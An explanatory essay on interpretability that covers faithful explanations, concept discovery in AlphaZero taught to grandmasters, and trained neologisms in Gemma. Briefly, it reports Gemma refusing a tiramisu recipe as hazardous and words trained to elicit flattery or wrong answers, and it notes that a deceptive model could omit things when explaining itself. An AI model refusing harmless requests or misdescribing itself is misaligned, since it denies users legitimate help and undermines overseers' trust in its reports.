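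The reply refutes the claim that a team always needs faithful explanations. It is a weaker reason to treat a chatbot like a colleague, because human colleagues can also predict one another by seeing much the same things, finding similar cases hard and often making similar mistakes. If a companion gives the wrong reason for a correct identification, the others can still guess that she will struggle in poor light. The same guess about a machine may be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux showed in experiments that people already expect an AI to find human problems hard in a human way, and an explanation that sounds human could plausibly strengthen that mistaken expectation.

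Unfaithful human explanations also cause harm. A manager who rejects applicants because of their accents, but sincerely believes the reason is the applicants' experience, may work smoothly with the rest of a hiring panel. The panel could discover the bias only by comparing decisions on similar applicants with different accents, which is essentially how *Biases in the Blind Spot* detected biases in models.

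### Reasons a partner can check

For a single decision, a partner mainly needs reasons she can check without relying on the machine. "The streaks meet in a dark spot" points the birdwatcher to a place in the photograph, while "its overall appearance is typical of the species" gives her nothing to inspect. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found that people judging an AI system's fact-checks consistently used the underlying evidence when they could easily open it. They opened it less often when they also had a verbal explanation, unless the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may not seem flawed, so the evidence should be at least as easy to see as the explanation.

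She also needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong, in words that match the model's actual confidence. A short statement may convey this better than a long argument. If her opinion was in the model's input, she needs to know that too, and she should not rely on finding this out from its reasoning. The simplest precaution is to get the model's answer before giving it her own.

The explanation must be faithful if she wants to know how the chatbot will behave on other cases, or whether it used something it should have ignored. She can test the explanation by changing the case. If the chatbot says it relied on the breast but changes its answer when she crops out the fence, its explanation was incomplete. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the explanation was complete, because the chatbot may have had several reasons that were each sufficient on their own.

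This kind of checking works only for things that can be named in the explanation. If the answer depends on a fine relation among feather edges that has no name, an explanation in ordinary English has to leave it out or substitute a familiar attribute, unless the birdwatcher first learns a new word for it.

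## Machine concepts that people have no words for

Before the birdwatcher can learn a word for a relation among feather edges, someone has to find that relation inside the network and check that a person can learn to recognise it. Researchers have come closest to doing both in chess, where they can use a long record of human games to tell roughly what people already know.

### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero

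AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network gives each possible move a probability and estimates how the game will end. A search program then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies and picks the most promising one.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained simple probes to read human concepts from the network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Many of the probes worked on the trained network but not on one with random weights, so AlphaZero had learned a good deal of human chess knowledge on its own.

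As AlphaZero grew stronger, its encoding of threats came to resemble Stockfish's and then moved away from it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar drift across the layers of a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", which may be too strong. A late layer only has to contain information that helps to choose a move, so the network may have used the human concept earlier and then dropped it.

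### Finding a concept without knowing what it is

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had defined. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's representation, and that AlphaZero's plans reveal which directions matter.

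The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, so it was expected to score about 61% against the other. The differences between the two versions came from what AlphaZero had learned late in training, which was therefore more likely to be advanced.

For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for the direction v with

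the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every move

Here z⁺ is the representation at some point in the chosen line, z⁻ is the representation at the same point in a worse line, and v·z means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in v to zero. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the difference needs some minimum size.)

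Suppose a representation has only two numbers. After one move, the chosen line gives (3, 1) and the worse line gives (1, 2). After the next, they give (2, 3) and (3, 1). The direction (1, 0) scores the chosen line higher after the first move, 3 against 1, but lower after the second, 2 against 3. The direction (0, 1) already scores it lower after the first move, 1 against 2. But (1, 1) scores it higher both times, 4 against 3 and then 5 against 4, so it could be the concept behind the plan. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality, so the chosen line had to score lower. Finding such a direction is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because any solution that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall.

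This produced many directions. Most were of no use for teaching because they represented known ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The first check was whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on prototypes learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Requiring a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, but these were not necessarily all too hard to teach, since a concept that every earlier version already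 knew would also be removed.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers rebuilt each remaining direction twice, once from the main directions in grandmasters' games and once from those in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error when rebuilt from human games − error when rebuilt from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters'. The filter kept a concept only if its score was above zero however many directions were used to reconstruct it. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the candidates. The remaining concepts may still include ideas that some people know but seldom use.

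### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles made from the prototypes of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. Puzzles were assigned at random to come before or after the study phase. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

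| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, apparently by counting one extra puzzle out of 16.)

All four improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles with this split can't give one below about 0.3 across concepts. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

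The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but every grandmaster studied the prototypes. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may start to distrust the natural move, and would then do better on any puzzle with a surprising answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely in players who routinely search for unobvious moves. A group that studied equally surprising positions without a common concept would have shown whether learning the concept caused the improvement. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

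The players' remarks suggest that the ideas were at least unfamiliar. They called them "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one idea was hard to spot even after they had seen the solution. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where the opponent could chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the opponent's king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. That trade normally loses, and it would have lost here too if the pawn had not advanced, but with the pawn forward it leaves White better off.

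A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. In it, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), covered far more players but was less controlled. It found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. They could learn from the program's moves without anyone extracting a concept from its network.

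### The argument for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, so they had no short way to discuss what they had learned. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new words, or neologisms, for this purpose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. Understanding a machine means getting its concepts across to people, and controlling it means getting human concepts across to the machine. Both are therefore problems of communication.
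3. Existing words stand for existing human concepts. If people use them for a machine's concepts, they will either misunderstand the machine or need a long explanation every time.
4. People and machines should therefore develop new words.

The cages that scored high on VGG-16's "animal" dimension illustrate the first step and also support the third. If researchers had given that dimension an invented name, nobody would have assumed that it meant "animal". Hewitt and colleagues make this point about a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. A new label reminds people that the machine's concept probably differs from theirs.

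The second step is more doubtful, because knowing that a classifier fails on dark photographs may be all the understanding a birdwatcher needs. The conclusion is also more modest than it sounds, since Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word only lets people refer to a concept, and that people must still learn what the word means.

### Training a word into a model

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before it does anything else. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word with a new embedding and freeze the rest of the model. They then put the word into ordinary requests, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjust only the new embedding:

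choose E to minimise the average of L(request, preferred answer, rejected answer)

E is the new word's embedding, and L falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Training changes only this embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In the researchers' first example, a test of response length, Gemma, a small Google model, never met requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words." The researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained that word on answers of the right length. Many more answers then met the limits.

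The second word stood for diversity. A stronger model wrote several answers to each question, each meant to differ from the ones before, and the researchers trained the new word to make Gemma favour later answers over earlier ones. They tested it by asking Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 tries. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more and its chance rose sharply.

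Both words communicate a human concept to the machine. A third was meant to communicate a machine concept to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the new word was trained to favour the highest-scoring ones. When the new word replaced "good" in requests for an "extremely good" answer, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Requests for an "extremely not good" answer scored 3.2. In the published example of an "extremely not good" answer, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. This does tell people something about Gemma, which often gave refusals its lowest scores, but people already had a word for refusal.

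### Asking a model what its new word means

A model that has learned a new word may be able to define it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a newer Gemma model words for seven simple concepts, using only examples of the words in use, and then asked it what the words meant. To check a definition, the researchers substituted it for the new word in a request and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way.

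The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%). Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into the description.

| What the word stood for | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
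| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, at 83% on average compared with 92%. Part of this result may be due to Gemini detecting Gemma's behavior from its replies. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

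An early version of the experiment produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity, while people do not.

This is good evidence for the objection that a shared word may mean different things to each side. "Lack" would pass the test as a fairly effective definition because the test measures a definition's effect on a model. A person who read it would learn nothing about brevity, or something false, so a definition meant for people needs to be tested on people.

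The seven concepts were also human ones, so people could check the definitions, but this leaves open whether the method can explain a concept that people lack. The closest attempt was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead. But people can use the word to request these answers and still not know what the answers have in common.

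Communication is also one-way for now, because the researchers let the model read new words but not write them. A chatbot with a word for the feather relation could respond when the birdwatcher used it, but could not use the word to explain its own answer.

### Whether old words would do

People can express many new ideas by combining words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description may exist for any concept, but argue that conversation would be very slow without short names. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they would struggle to talk about houseboats.

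AlphaZero's chess gives some support to both views. Each part of the bishop plan has a name, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing the queen. But when Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the two plans shared, they wrote that the concept seems to "exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses". This description fits so many plans that it would not help anyone choose a move, and the grandmaster learned more from the examples than the description could have conveyed.

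One case from medicine suggests that existing words can be enough to describe what a network has learned. The company Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on DNA, and it can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. In 2026, Goodfire examined how it did so and found that fragment length mattered most. A simple model that used only fragment lengths reached an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, which describes the company's own work, the simple model also worked on an independent group of patients. The trade magazine GEN explains that the fragments reflect, among other things, how cells died.

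The network revealed an unexpected use for fragment length, a property that people could already name in plain terms. Doctors can add such a discovery directly to their vocabulary, and it might even serve as an attribute in a concept bottleneck model.

However, researchers can describe a regularity plainly only if they have found words for it, so published successes are weak evidence of how many regularities can't easily be put into words. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports mixed results in biology. Sparse autoencoders have found features in protein models that match well-established concepts, such as the sites where molecules bind, but results from models of single cells have been more discouraging.

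A machine concept can also be expressed as an algorithm, rather than through words or examples. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that researchers found a structure in a single-cell model that corresponds to the formation of blood cells, extracted it as a reusable algorithm and compressed it into a form that people can interpret. A biologist could inspect and run such an algorithm without having a name for what it computes.

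Any such discovery begins as a fact about the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating it as a hypothesis about the world and testing it independently of the network if possible, because a model may rely on patterns that differ from the processes behind its data. For example, fragment length could have been another hospital label if one clinic had stored its blood samples differently, so testing on independent patients matters more than how neat the explanation is.

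### What a name cannot teach

Some regularities may be too complex for people to learn. Scores did not improve on five of the 13 chess concepts, even though the pupils were among the best players in the world. With only about four puzzles before the teaching and four after, it is impossible to tell whether a concept was too hard or the set of puzzles was unlucky. But Schut and colleagues chose champions because they expected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn the concepts. Most users are not at those limits and may need a different kind of teaching.

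Other regularities may be quite simple but invisible to people. Hewitt and colleagues expect that adversarial examples will continue to exist and that people will not be able to reason about them. If a classifier relies on a faint pixel pattern, naming the pattern won't let the birdwatcher see it. The classifier could still report that the pattern was present, and this might be a useful warning if she had learned that answers based on it were often wrong. She would then be using the name without having the concept behind it.

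### Models as teachers

A fixed set of puzzles or definitions does not change to address what a particular learner has misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should actively teach its users about itself. The model would keep track of what the user knows, offer explanations without waiting for a question, and adjust them over a long conversation. The user, in turn, would gradually learn to predict the model.

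Their main example is an imaginary chess tutor based on AlphaZero. The tutor detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduces a concept under the invented name "super_chess_37", and designs puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The player can ask why a different move would fail. The grandmasters could not ask such questions, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding this option.

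The idea is plausible because good human teachers work this way, but Kim and colleagues present no experiment. They say it suits cooperative models. A deceptive model could leave out anything, so they recommend inspecting the network directly where safety is at stake. Even an honest model might describe itself wrongly, as Claude did when it said it carried the 1. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the course of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for others to check.

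The learner's results are easier to check than the conversation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a machine an "ultra-strong" learner if it can communicate what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's own performance. Two groups of birdwatchers could test this for the feather relation. One group would study pairs of photographs that illustrate it, with or without a tutor and a new word, and the other would study ordinary pairs of the same two species. Both groups would then identify new birds without help. If the first group did better, the relation would be teachable and useful, even if no one could define it.

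That result would not prove that the birdwatchers had learned the classifier's concept, since they might have relied on some other difference in the photographs. To test this, researchers could choose pictures in which the feather relation indicates one species and the more obvious markings indicate the other. People who had learned the same concept should sort those pictures largely as the classifier does, including the ones it gets wrong.
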